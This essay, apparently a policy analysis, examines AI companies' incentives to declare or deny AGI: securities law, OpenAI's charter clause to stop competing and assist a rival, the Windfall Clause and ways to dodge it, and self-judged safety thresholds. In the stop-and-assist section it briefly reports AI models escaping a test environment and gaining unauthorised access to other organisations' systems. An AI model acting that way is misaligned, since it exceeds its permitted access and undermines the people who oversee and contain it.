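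With Microsoft's clause gone, investors became the people most likely to sue over a false claim of AGI. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits misleading investors about an important fact in connection with buying or selling shares. The rule covers both private and public companies, but investors have to show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. The Securities Act of 1933 is stricter about IPO filings. If they contain an important false statement, investors can recover losses from the company even if it made an honest mistake.

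Brockman's wording would be hard to challenge under either law. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about such filings, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Brockman said what he "personally" thought and left others to decide. Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over vague boasts, on the ground that no reasonable investor relies on them. "Welcome to the AGI era" probably counts as one. OpenAI's lawyers could add that its chief executive had called AGI a marketing term.

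A firmer claim in the IPO documents would be riskier. The court in *Omnicare* also said that a sincere opinion can mislead if the company omits facts that undercut the basis investors would expect it to have. If OpenAI wrote "we believe we have achieved AGI" but had an unpublished GDPval result showing that professionals beat Astra at most tasks, investors could argue that OpenAI had misled them, even if every director believed the statement.

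In the cut-off model, these laws raise the penalty for a wrong declaration. If OpenAI sold $40 billion of shares and a firm claim of AGI raised the price by 2 percent, it would gain $0.8 billion. If a wrong claim had a one-in-four chance of costing it $4 billion in damages, the expected penalty would be $1 billion and the cut-off would be 20 percent. With a one-in-two chance, the cut-off would rise to 60 percent. The law therefore deters a loose claim only if investors have a good chance of proving it wrong, which they would struggle to do while the meaning of AGI is in dispute.

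The timing of a claim can also matter, because a company may not offer shares to the public before it files its IPO documents. The SEC can treat publicity that raises interest in the shares as an offer. It allows ordinary product news for customers, which probably covers the launch of Astra. But if an executive told the press that AGI would make OpenAI's shares valuable, the SEC could delay the IPO.

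Investors have much less protection against a company that keeps quiet about AGI. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence violates Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements only if it makes something the company has said misleading. Companies must disclose more in IPO documents, but otherwise a company that would take on burdensome duties on reaching AGI would risk little under this rule by saying nothing. OpenAI's charter, which its April deal with Microsoft did not change, still contains such duties.

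## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a rival close to AGI

In 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

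This *stop-and-assist clause* depends on a finding about a rival's system, whereas the Microsoft clause depended on a finding about OpenAI's own. OpenAI has weaker evidence about a rival than about itself, so it can more easily explain that evidence away.

### What OpenAI would have to decide

OpenAI named no outside judge, so it decides for itself whether a rival qualifies.

The word "project" is broad enough to cover a company, a government programme or a group of universities. OpenAI loses almost nothing by accepting that a rival is a project, because that alone doesn't oblige OpenAI to stop competing with the rival or assist it. The word matters most for a lab inside a larger company, such as Google DeepMind, since assisting the lab would also mean assisting Google.

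"Value-aligned" presumably means sharing OpenAI's aim that AGI should benefit everyone, but companies with the same aim can disagree about how to pursue it. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, Revell (2026) reports that Altman pushed back in October against Anthropic's call for slower AI development. OpenAI could treat this as a difference in values, or as a disagreement about pace between people who want the same outcome. If OpenAI called Anthropic value-aligned, it would be harder to tell recruits and customers that it matters which of the two companies reaches AGI first.

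"Safety-conscious" is a little easier to judge, because companies publish safety policies and test results. The term describes how carefully a project works, not whether its systems turn out to be safe. OpenAI would help a rival with regulators and cautious customers by accepting that it is safety-conscious. OpenAI would also give up one of its easiest grounds for refusing to stop competing.

Admitting that a rival is close to AGI would cost OpenAI more than any other admission. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and few investors would pay much for a company that expected to stop competing. The suggested trigger is also very sensitive to small changes in a forecast, and an honest forecaster could easily be wrong about AGI by a year. Suppose OpenAI thinks a rival has an even chance of building AGI within two years, which is right at the threshold.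 If OpenAI changes its estimate to an even chance within three years, and the chance of success is the same every month, the rival's two-year chance falls to 37 percent.

The words "before we do" could mean that the rival must get close to AGI before OpenAI gets close, in which case OpenAI has no duty while it is level or ahead. They could also mean only that the rival gets close before OpenAI has built AGI. Suppose the rival has a 55 percent chance of success within two years and OpenAI has a 70 percent chance. OpenAI could keep competing under the first reading but would have to stop under the second. The suggested trigger fits the second reading better because it depends only on the rival's chance of success.

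In the cut-off model, OpenAI has little financial incentive to make an honest finding. Suppose keeping the promise would cost OpenAI a tenth of its $852 billion valuation, or about $85 billion, which is surely too low for a company that has to stop competing. If OpenAI gains nothing from the finding, it will make it only if the expected penalty for staying silent is at least $85 billion. With a one-in-ten chance of a successful challenge, the penalty would have to be about $850 billion, or roughly the company's entire valuation.

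### How the clause can reward haste

OpenAI can avoid acting on its promise by predicting that AGI is further off, judging itself ahead of its rivals, or doubting their safety. Predicting a later date is awkward for a company that raises money partly on the prospect of AGI. Judging itself ahead is more convenient, because it can then tell investors that AGI is near and the public that no rival will get there first.

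OpenAI could also say that it has already built AGI. No rival could then come close "before we do", so the duty would never begin. Brockman's remark in September that he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI could support this defence, though he made no formal declaration. The defence would fail if a rival had come close before OpenAI built AGI, since the duty would have started then.

The clause can therefore reward OpenAI for declaring AGI early, even though it seems to reward delay. Suppose OpenAI sees a 40 percent chance that it will have to keep its promise, and would lose 20 units by doing so. Declaring its own AGI first would avoid an average loss of 8 units. If the expected penalty for a wrong declaration is 10 units and there is no penalty for silence, OpenAI would declare once it saw a 20 percent chance that its system is AGI. If nobody could enforce the promise, declaring would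 save nothing, and OpenAI would declare only if it were certain. If nothing else changed, stronger enforcement would make a premature declaration more attractive.

The promise could also make OpenAI work faster. A company that expects to lose its business if a rival gets close to AGI has a strong incentive to build it first, even if it has to cut safety testing. OpenAI made the promise to prevent this race. One remedy would be to let the same outside panel judge both companies' systems, so that OpenAI couldn't end its obligation just by announcing that it had built AGI itself.

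### The argument that the clause already applied

According to an argument from March 2026, OpenAI should already have stopped competing and started assisting a rival. Altman had said publicly that AGI was near, and rivals' models ranked above OpenAI's on public leaderboards. Under this argument, the promise applied if at least one of those rivals was value-aligned and safety-conscious.

Altman's timelines don't show that the suggested trigger has been met, because predicting that somebody will soon build AGI is different from predicting that a particular rival will. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that at least one of three equally strong labs succeeds within two years. If their chances are independent, each lab has only about a 42 percent chance, which is below the threshold. Altman may also have been predicting OpenAI's own success, or exaggerating to attract investors.

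The best reply is that the labs' chances are not independent, because they use similar methods and chips and their researchers move between them. If the labs would all succeed or fail together, each would have an 80 percent chance, well above the threshold. Their chances are probably partly correlated. Altman's optimism is therefore some evidence that rivals were close, and OpenAI would have needed a reason to think its own path to AGI was much shorter than theirs.

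The leaderboards are weaker evidence. On one popular kind, people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The votes measure which released model people like better, not how far either is from outperforming humans at most paid work. A model that writes friendlier answers can gain votes without getting better at accounting. The gaps can also be tiny, since a 20-point lead on the usual scale means voters prefer the leader's answer only about 53 percent of the time. Unreleased models don't appear, though they may be the ones closest to AGI.

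A defender of the argument could answer that outsiders have to use the evidence they can get, and that OpenAI could publish better evidence if the rankings were misleading. A rival's year-long lead on many different tests would be hard to dismiss. The leaderboards may also be unnecessary, because the rival doesn't have to be ahead if "before we do" means only that OpenAI hasn't built AGI yet.

The argument also needs a safety-conscious rival. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit oversight of OpenAI, points out that Anthropic's models, like Meta's, have since gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after being left without proper isolation. OpenAI would struggle to use this against Anthropic, because in July it disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging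 Face. The campaign considers that incident arguably the most serious of the three companies'. A safety-conscious project can have accidents, and a standard that disqualified Anthropic for one would probably disqualify OpenAI too.

OpenAI's promise seems to oblige it at least to start negotiating when a rival gets close to AGI. As a last defence, OpenAI could argue that no duty begins until it signs an agreement, because it said that a typical trigger "might be" better-than-even odds and that it would settle the details case by case. But then OpenAI could avoid the duty forever by never opening talks.

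The March argument makes it reasonable to ask OpenAI for its own estimate of each leading rival's chances of reaching AGI, since OpenAI could hardly keep the promise without one. The argument doesn't prove that any rival had crossed the threshold.

### Whether the promise still stands

On 26 April 2026, a day before the Microsoft contract changed, OpenAI published new principles by Altman. The five headings are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The stop-and-assist clause doesn't appear under any of them.

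The nearest equivalent to this promise is Altman's statement that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Under this principle, OpenAI could keep competing once the problems were solved, and it would never have to admit that anyone else was ahead.

Some readers concluded that OpenAI had dropped the promise. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that the company would no longer step aside. In *Their principles*, the newsletter writer caput calls the promise the "merge clause" and counts 12 mentions of AGI in the old charter and two in the new document.

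But Altman's document doesn't repeal or even mention the charter. Two months later, on 24 June, the charter was still on OpenAI's website, with the promise intact and an opening line describing it as the principles "we use" to carry out the mission. OpenAI had published two sets of principles without explaining how they fit together. Altman had promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", so it would be odd to drop such a famous promise by leaving it out. More likely, OpenAI wanted to stop talking about the clause without the trouble of formally withdrawing it.

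Withdrawing the promise would be difficult, because two state governments have an interest in the charter. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's reorganisation in return for several commitments. One of these, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), is that the new for-profit company will use the charter's principles to carry out its mission. A table that Not For Private Gain published after the reorganisation lists the stop-and-assist clause among the safeguards that survived, "along with rest of the OpenAI Charter".

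Another commitment, which could matter even more, requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires the company to put the same rule in its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI placed the stop-and-assist clause under the heading "Long-term safety". If a decision under that clause counts as a safety issue, the directors would have to ignore the $85 billion in the earlier example.

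Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. Even directors who ignored money completely could rely on forecasts by staff who own shares, and decide in good faith that the rival's chance of reaching AGI was only 45 percent. In September 2026, Zico Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. He chairs the committee that can halt a release on safety grounds, but that power doesn't obviously extend to making OpenAI assist Anthropic.

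OpenAI's descriptions of the clause have also varied. Its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the clause as evidence that the company's structure gives it good incentives. The essay describes the clause as being about "assisting other organizations to advance safety" instead of racing with them, which sounds milder than ending competition with a rival. It also cites a second safeguard, a cap on investors' returns, which the 2025 reorganisation removed.

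By June 2026, OpenAI (2026) was telling policymakers that the five new principles guided its work. Not For Private Gain asked the company in September to confirm that it still stood by the charter's stop-and-assist clause and to describe how it was preparing to carry it out. It is unclear whether anyone could enforce the clause in court. The promise is still in place, but the company gives little sign of planning to act on it.

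OpenAI also has a reasonable argument against the clause. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), the company argues that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. The charter itself commits OpenAI to avoid helping anyone "unduly concentrate power". If OpenAI stopped competing and helped the leading lab, that lab might control AGI with no close competitor. OpenAI could have made this objection in 2018, but it then considered a hurried race the greater danger.

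### Altman's remarks about Anthropic

At a New York Times conference on 18 November 2026, an interviewer asked Altman whether Anthropic's approach to AI development was safe. "I don't know," he said, adding that Anthropic probably didn't know what OpenAI was doing either. Katz (2026) notes in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* that Anthropic was expected to start trading on the stock market the next day.

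Altman was giving an opinion about a company that competes with his for customers and investors, on a question close to one of the clause's conditions. He wasn't applying the charter, though, and a person can be safety-conscious without anyone knowing whether their work is safe. Under the clause, "I don't know" would have the same effect as "no", because OpenAI would have no duty until it was satisfied that the rival qualified.

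None of this proves that Altman spoke out of self-interest. Anthropic keeps much of its work secret, so he may have been telling the truth. He also said that racing with so little knowledge of each other's work was bad and called for more caution, which would be an odd thing to say if he only wanted to disparage a competitor. But outsiders can't tell from such statements whether the doubt is sincere or just convenient.

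More evidence would make it harder to stay in doubt. OpenAI and Anthropic briefly opened their models to each other for safety tests in 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. If they did so every few months, each would know much more about the other's released models, though perhaps not about the unreleased ones that matter most for the clause.

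### A neutral judge and terms agreed in advance

In July 2026, Altman himself called for something like a neutral judge, an international forum led by the United States that would provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he wanted government representatives and independent experts to take part, and hoped the forum would guard against unsafe racing. Such a body could estimate each lab's chance of building AGI within two years, and OpenAI could promise to accept the estimate.

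Outside evaluators already working inside the companies might be able to start sooner. In November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began admitting evaluators from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, under rules that cover conflicts of interest and disputes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced in September that his company would give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access. If the same evaluator worked inside both companies, it could compare their unreleased models without showing either company the other's secrets. But OpenAI's evaluators were admitted to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so they would need a wider assignment to judge how close a company is to AGI.

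Even a neutral judge would struggle with a two-year forecast, because nobody can check it until the two years are over. The companies could agree on a measurement instead. One candidate, from OpenAI's November proposal for shared safety standards, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the company would use perplexity alongside other tests to decide when a model had reached a threshold for extra safety checks. The company did not specify the exact threshold.

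A perplexity threshold would be harder to dispute than the phrase "close to AGI", provided that every lab used the same passages and none had trained on them. But a model can predict text very well and still be bad at finishing a week's work. A better trigger would combine perplexity with tests of long, paid tasks, and the labs would have to set the pass mark before knowing which of them would reach it first.

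The terms should also define "assist". OpenAI could lend the rival researchers, share its safety methods or hand over its computers, and these would require OpenAI to give up very different amounts. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology might once have stopped OpenAI from giving its models to a competitor, but those rights stopped being exclusive in April 2026.

### Mutual promises and competition law

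A one-sided promise is hard for OpenAI to keep because only OpenAI can lose by it. If several labs made the same promise, each would risk having to stop competing in return for a chance of receiving help.

Suppose two labs are equally likely to take the lead, AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and a race carries a 20 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Each lab can expect 40 from racing. If they agree beforehand that the lab behind will stand down, and this removes the danger, each can expect 50, so both should sign. But once a lab learns that it is behind, it will get nothing by keeping the promise and might get 10 by racing. The labs could solve this by agreeing in advance that the leader will pay the other 20. They would also need a rule for ties. Without one, if each had a 55 percent chance of success within two years, both could be bound to stop and assist the other.

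The companies are discussing a simpler arrangement in which they would all slow down together. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported in September that Altman expected the leading labs to agree on a plan to address safety risks. It was unclear what a slowdown would involve or how the labs would monitor one another. In *AI policy window*, published the same month, OpenAI promised to build voluntary standards with other labs, with or without government support. A joint slowdown would leave every company in business, and none would have to admit that a competitor was winning. But it would do less than the 2018 promise if the labs later resumed racing.

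An agreement with a rival that OpenAI will stop competing could violate competition law, whereas a company that decides by itself to stop making a product usually breaks no rule. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting the rival would almost certainly require a contract with it, as the charter anticipates.

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & antitrust*, examined 14 forms of cooperation between AI companies, including OpenAI's clause, under European Union law. They concluded that several could break Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Article 101 exempts an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, but only if its restrictions are necessary and it doesn't eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Safer AI might well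 count as a benefit to consumers. The condition on competition would be harder to meet if only a few labs could build the most advanced systems and one of them withdrew to help another.

People inside American labs also worry that working together could attract antitrust scrutiny, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which quotes Anthropic's request for guidance from regulators. US policy is more favourable to joint research that takes place before a product reaches the market and doesn't needlessly restrict later competition, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. That would help an agreement to share safety research much more than one under which OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT to help Anthropic.

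Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". The legal risk is real, but a company that would rather keep competing could also use it as a plausible excuse to do nothing. OpenAI could weaken that excuse by drafting an agreement now and asking regulators which parts they would allow. If it waited until a rival was two years from AGI, the regulators' review could use up much of the time the clause was meant to save.

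## The Windfall Clause: a duty triggered by profits

OpenAI's promise to assist a rival depends on a forecast about AGI that nobody can check when it matters. A company could instead promise to give money away once its profits pass a fixed level. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits if they ever earn more than any company has before. The money would go to a *distributor*, an organisation that would spend it for the public good, such as on helping people who had lost their jobs to AI.

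### What a company would owe

The proposal includes an illustrative schedule that works like income tax bands. The bands are based on a company's yearly profit before income tax relative to world output, which is the value of everything the world produces that year.

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Part of the slice the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
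| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one of the proposal's examples, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2,412 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $2,320 billion. That comes to about $488 billion, a little under 10 percent of its profit.

Even the world's most profitable company would need several hundred billion dollars more in annual profit to reach the 20 percent band, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. The 1 percent band is mostly for giving companies practice at paying. With world output at roughly $110 trillion, a company that earned $150 billion in annual profit would owe $400 million. After years of such payments, a company would also find it hard to argue in court that it had never meant to be bound.

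O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign while a windfall is unlikely, because the expected cost of the promise is then low. Their example is a company in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of reaching the 2060 profits and paying $488 billion every year from then on. Discounted to 2019, the expected cost is about $650 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave that year. (They multiply by 0.9 for each year. The usual way to discount at 10 percent is to divide by 1.1, which gives about $1.1 billion.) In return, the company could hope for goodwill from customers, staff and governments from the day it signed.

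### What audited accounts settle

Under this schedule, a finding requires only two numbers, the company's profit and an estimate of world output from a body such as the World Bank. Nobody has to decide whether a system outperforms humans or whether to measure work by pay or by headcount. The company still prepares its own accounts, but auditors check them, and managers who falsify them can go to prison. The trigger also counts only profit the company has already earned, whereas a forecast could have satisfied the $100 billion test in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

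This advantage depends on counting profit from every source. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), a shorter conference version of the proposal, describes a windfall as profit that a company could not earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI capabilities". If a contract used those words as its test, a company could claim that its profit came from advertising or cloud storage, and the parties would again have to argue about what its AI can do.

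### Ways to shrink or delay the payment

A company can't easily lie about its profit, but it has a lot of control over how much profit it makes, when, and in which part of the business. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw several ways to exploit this control and acknowledged that there are probably others.

One way to avoid the duty is to book the profit in a subsidiary that never signed, perhaps in a low-tax country. *The Windfall Clause* proposes that the contract bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits, wherever it earns them. This works well for companies that the parent controls, but less well for a venture with several owners. Microsoft, for example, holds a 27% stake in OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). Accounting rules usually make an investor with such a stake report only its share of the other company's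 profit.

The bands give companies a strong incentive to split their profits. At today's world output, one company earning $2 trillion would owe about $190 billion. If four signatories with no other profits each owned a quarter of a venture that earned the same amount but hadn't signed the clause, each would report $500 billion and owe $3.9 billion, for a total of less than $16 billion. The drafters could prevent this by applying the bands to the venture's whole profit and dividing the bill among its owners.

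A company can't avoid the donation by paying out its profit as dividends. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the law requires a company to account for its debts before it pays shareholders, and the schedule counts profit before dividends. Salaries do reduce profit, however, and the proposal includes no specific safeguard against using them to shrink the donation. In the 20 percent band, a $10 billion staff bonus cuts the donation by $2 billion. Outside shareholders would object to losing the other $8 billion, but a company owned mostly by its staff would have little reason not to pay the bonus.

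Reinvestment is probably the clause's biggest gap for an AI company, which can always find a use for more computers. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw that a company might make unnecessary investments to keep its profits low. They argued that it would never gain by wasting money, because it would always keep at least half of each extra dollar of profit. That is true of pure waste, but not of spending that returns only slightly less than it costs. Suppose a company in the 20 percent band spends $100 billion on rented computing that is worth only $85 billion to its shareholders. Without the clause, the shareholders would lose $15 billion. With it, they gain $5 billion, because they would have kept only $80 billion of the profit.

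If the company builds its own data centres, its accounts spread the cost over the years it expects to use them. A $500 billion programme reduces yearly profit by $100 billion if the equipment is expected to last five years and by $125 billion if it is expected to last four. Auditors would accept either figure if the company could justify it. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the accounting rules for later but say the rules should let companies reinvest prudently without a penalty. An AI company could call nearly any chip purchase prudent, so a generous version of that rule could postpone the donations for a decade.

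The company could also sell the technology to a buyer that never signed the clause. Suppose the technology is worth $3 trillion and a fifth of that would go to the distributor, leaving $2.4 trillion for shareholders. The buyer offers $2.7 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would keep only $2.16 trillion after paying out a fifth, and the directors should refuse.

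This reply assumes that the buyer pays the company. The company could instead put the technology in a separate business and give that business's shares to its own shareholders. Under American accounting rules, the company would usually record no profit from this. The shareholders could then sell those shares for $2.7 trillion and keep all of it. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on directors' loyalty to shareholders to stop a cheap sale, but that loyalty would give directors a reason to make this transfer. A better safeguard would be a term forbidding the company to transfer the technology unless the recipient takes on the same duty.

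The company can also owe less by licensing the technology instead of selling it. At today's world output, it would owe about $390 billion if it sold the technology for $3 trillion in one year, but only $1.9 billion a year, or $19 billion in total, if it licensed it for $300 billion a year over ten years. The contract could address this by counting the full value of a long licence in the year the company grants it.

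### If the company owed once it declared AGI

Suppose the company that earns $2 trillion had promised to pay the same $190 billion a year, but only from the day it declared AGI. Each year it delayed the declaration would then save it $190 billion. Like OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, this version would give the company an incentive to delay unless the expected penalty for doing so was at least as large as the saving.

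Under the profit trigger, the company would find it much harder to avoid most of the donation. To reduce it from $190 billion to $10 billion, the company would have to remove $900 billion of profit from its accounts, and shareholders would want to know where it had gone. Managers also like to report high profits because their pay and the share price depend on profits. By contrast, silence about AGI need not put off investors, because executives can still praise the technology informally, as Brockman did.

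An AGI trigger could have the advantage of taking effect sooner than a profit trigger. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a monopolist whose AI replaces some workers. When companies first adopt the AI, those workers' losses grow in proportion to its improvement, while the monopolist's profit grows roughly with the square of it. With invented numbers, an improvement of 1 might cost workers 10 and earn the monopolist 1, and an improvement of 2 might cost them 20 and earn it 4. Profit would not cover the losses until the improvement reached 10. A clause triggered only by enormous profits could therefore leave the first people who lose their jobs with nothing. But an AGI clause would help them only if the company declared AGI, and it would have a strong incentive not to.

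A duty to share profits might also make companies less hasty. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, so labs deploy AGI before they have tested it properly. If rivals share the prize equally, the pressure to rush disappears, and the paper suggests a windfall clause as a way to do this. The 2020 schedule would do much less, because at a profit of $2 trillion the winner would keep more than 90 percent, and the rest would go to the public instead of the losing lab.

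### Directors and courts

Shareholders might sue directors who promised to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, should judge the promise by what directors could expect when they made it. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. He later made more than $5 billion from them, but that doesn't make the original grant excessive. Shareholders would normally have only three years after the signing to sue.

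This defence gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely. If a company had a 10 percent chance of owing $190 billion a year, starting in ten years, the expected cost would be about $81 billion, compared with $1.1 billion in the earlier example. Directors could hardly present that as an ordinary charitable gift. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive.

Once a company has signed, the distributor has to be able to enforce the contract. American courts often enforce promises to charities, and the distributor could strengthen its case by giving something in return, such as publicity for the donations. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that the company pay the distributor's legal fees and share with the distributor any AI that would give the company an advantage in court.

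The hardest case is a breach before any windfall. If the company moves its technology out of reach two years before the profits arrive, it hasn't missed a payment, so the distributor has to sue for the lost chance of future payments. English courts, for instance, value lost chances but disregard those they consider too speculative. If the distributor really had an even chance of receiving $500 billion, its loss would be $250 billion, but a judge who put the chance at one in a hundred would award $5 billion. A well-advised company might find it cheaper to break the contract than to keep it. The judge would also have to estimate how likely the company was to build transformative AI, which is very close to the question the profit trigger was meant to avoid.

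Paying in shares would help with this. O'Keefe and colleagues consider giving the recipient bonds that turn into shares once the company earns windfall profits. The directors would then owe duties to the recipient as a shareholder, and the recipient would no longer have to argue about each year's profit.

### OpenAI's profit cap, renegotiated

A company may not need a loophole to avoid a duty triggered by profits if it can persuade the other party to change the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues cited OpenAI's cap on investors' returns as a precedent for the Windfall Clause. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and profits above the cap were to go to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI removed the caps in 2025, before it had made an annual profit.

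Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI can not have money both ways* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that the caps had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not with many strong competitors. If competition was going to hold profits down, the caps would have cost investors very little. But investors seem to have expected the caps to matter, since half of a $40 billion investment by the Japanese group SoftBank depended on a restructuring that lifted the cap, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*. Some investors may simply have wanted ordinary shares that they could sell more easily.

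The nonprofit received a 26 percent stake, which is worth more than its old rights if OpenAI does fairly well and much less if it does spectacularly well. If investors were entitled to $275 billion, as Musk's expert witness estimated, and OpenAI eventually paid out $300 billion, the nonprofit would have got about $25 billion under the caps, compared with $78 billion from its stake. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the figures would be about $4.7 trillion and $1.3 trillion. (This leaves out the yearly increases in the caps, later investors, and the nonprofit's warrant for extra shares.)

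In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), stresses that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* calls the loss of the caps enormous and says the warrant makes up for only a little of it. Both descriptions are fair, because the nonprofit gained money in ordinary futures but gave it up in the extreme ones that the Windfall Clause is meant for.

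The nonprofit's board also governed the company, so it was badly placed to negotiate hard with it. An independent distributor would be tougher, but it might still give up a 1 percent chance of $500 billion for $10 billion today, which would be a good deal in expected value. To protect the public in the unlikely case that the $500 billion would have come due, the contract could require a court to approve any change.

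*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Mueller and Harack, 2021) is more optimistic. In its model of competing AI developers, companies often gain by joining a windfall clause and rarely want to withdraw. At OpenAI, however, some of the pressure came from a new investor, who had never agreed to the original bargain.

### Newer proposals

No AI company appears to have signed the Windfall Clause, including OpenAI, which helped to fund the 2020 report. In a recent proposal, *The Intelligence Dividend*, the product manager Valenti writes that the idea has "mostly sat on the shelf". Valenti would keep a profit-based duty and add a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on the electricity that large AI data centres use. At $3, a one-gigawatt data centre running all year would pay about $26 million. Companies couldn't reduce that bill through clever bookkeeping, although one with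 its own power plant might avoid the utility's meter unless the rules covered it. The fee would start immediately but raise very little compared with a windfall.

American politicians have become more interested in taking shares in AI companies. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax that AI companies would pay in shares, and that President Trump is considering voluntary government stakes. Sanders cited the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who suggest a one-time tax and a public fund to hold the shares.

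A one-time tax in shares would not depend on a finding of AGI or extraordinary profit, so the company would have no trigger to delay. If it later spun off its best technology to its shareholders, the fund would get its portion like any other shareholder. The Windfall Trust, which studies how to share the gains from AI, objects that the profits may go to the AI companies' suppliers or customers instead, and that a government that owns part of an AI company may be reluctant to regulate it. It also objects that an American fund would do nothing for most of the world's population, whom O'Keefe and colleagues wanted their clause to benefit too.

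## Safety thresholds that companies judge for themselves, and tests fixed in advance

Before AI companies release a major model, they already test it and judge the results against safety thresholds that they wrote themselves.

AI companies set these thresholds in their safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Self-certification is routine under these frameworks, since the company writes the threshold, tests the model and decides whether the model has crossed it. If it has, the company may face tighter security requirements, restrictions on customers or a delayed release, and the finding usually brings in no money to offset these burdens.

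The cut-off model predicts that a company in this position will conclude too rarely that its AI has crossed a safety threshold. Yet OpenAI placed Astra at its "critical" level for cybersecurity and slowed the release. The penalty for silence may explain this, since criminals may soon find a dangerous hacking ability that a company overlooks. By contrast, outsiders may not notice for a year if the company overlooks the point at which AI began to speed up its own research.

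### Who decides, and who may object

All three leading companies keep the decision in-house.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Who may object | A trust can order an outside review; staff can report breaches | The board can reverse a decision | No outsider has a vote |
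| Top threshold for speeding up AI research | Progress at double the earlier rate | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates |

AI that tripled the pace of progress could cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's wording contains no number, so the company could argue that the same AI had or had not crossed its threshold.

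Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the fullest rules on objections. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, approve each Risk Report, the company's periodic assessment of its models' dangers. They then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. The report needs the approval of the board and trust only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

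An outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the AI-research threshold, so the requirement depends on the company's own judgment. The trust can order a review even when none is required, under a power it gained in April 2026, and Anthropic has also invited reviewers voluntarily.

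Employees may be best placed to object. Anthropic must show the full report to at least 200 of them, and employees can report breaches anonymously. But those who own shares have a reason to hope nothing slows the company down.

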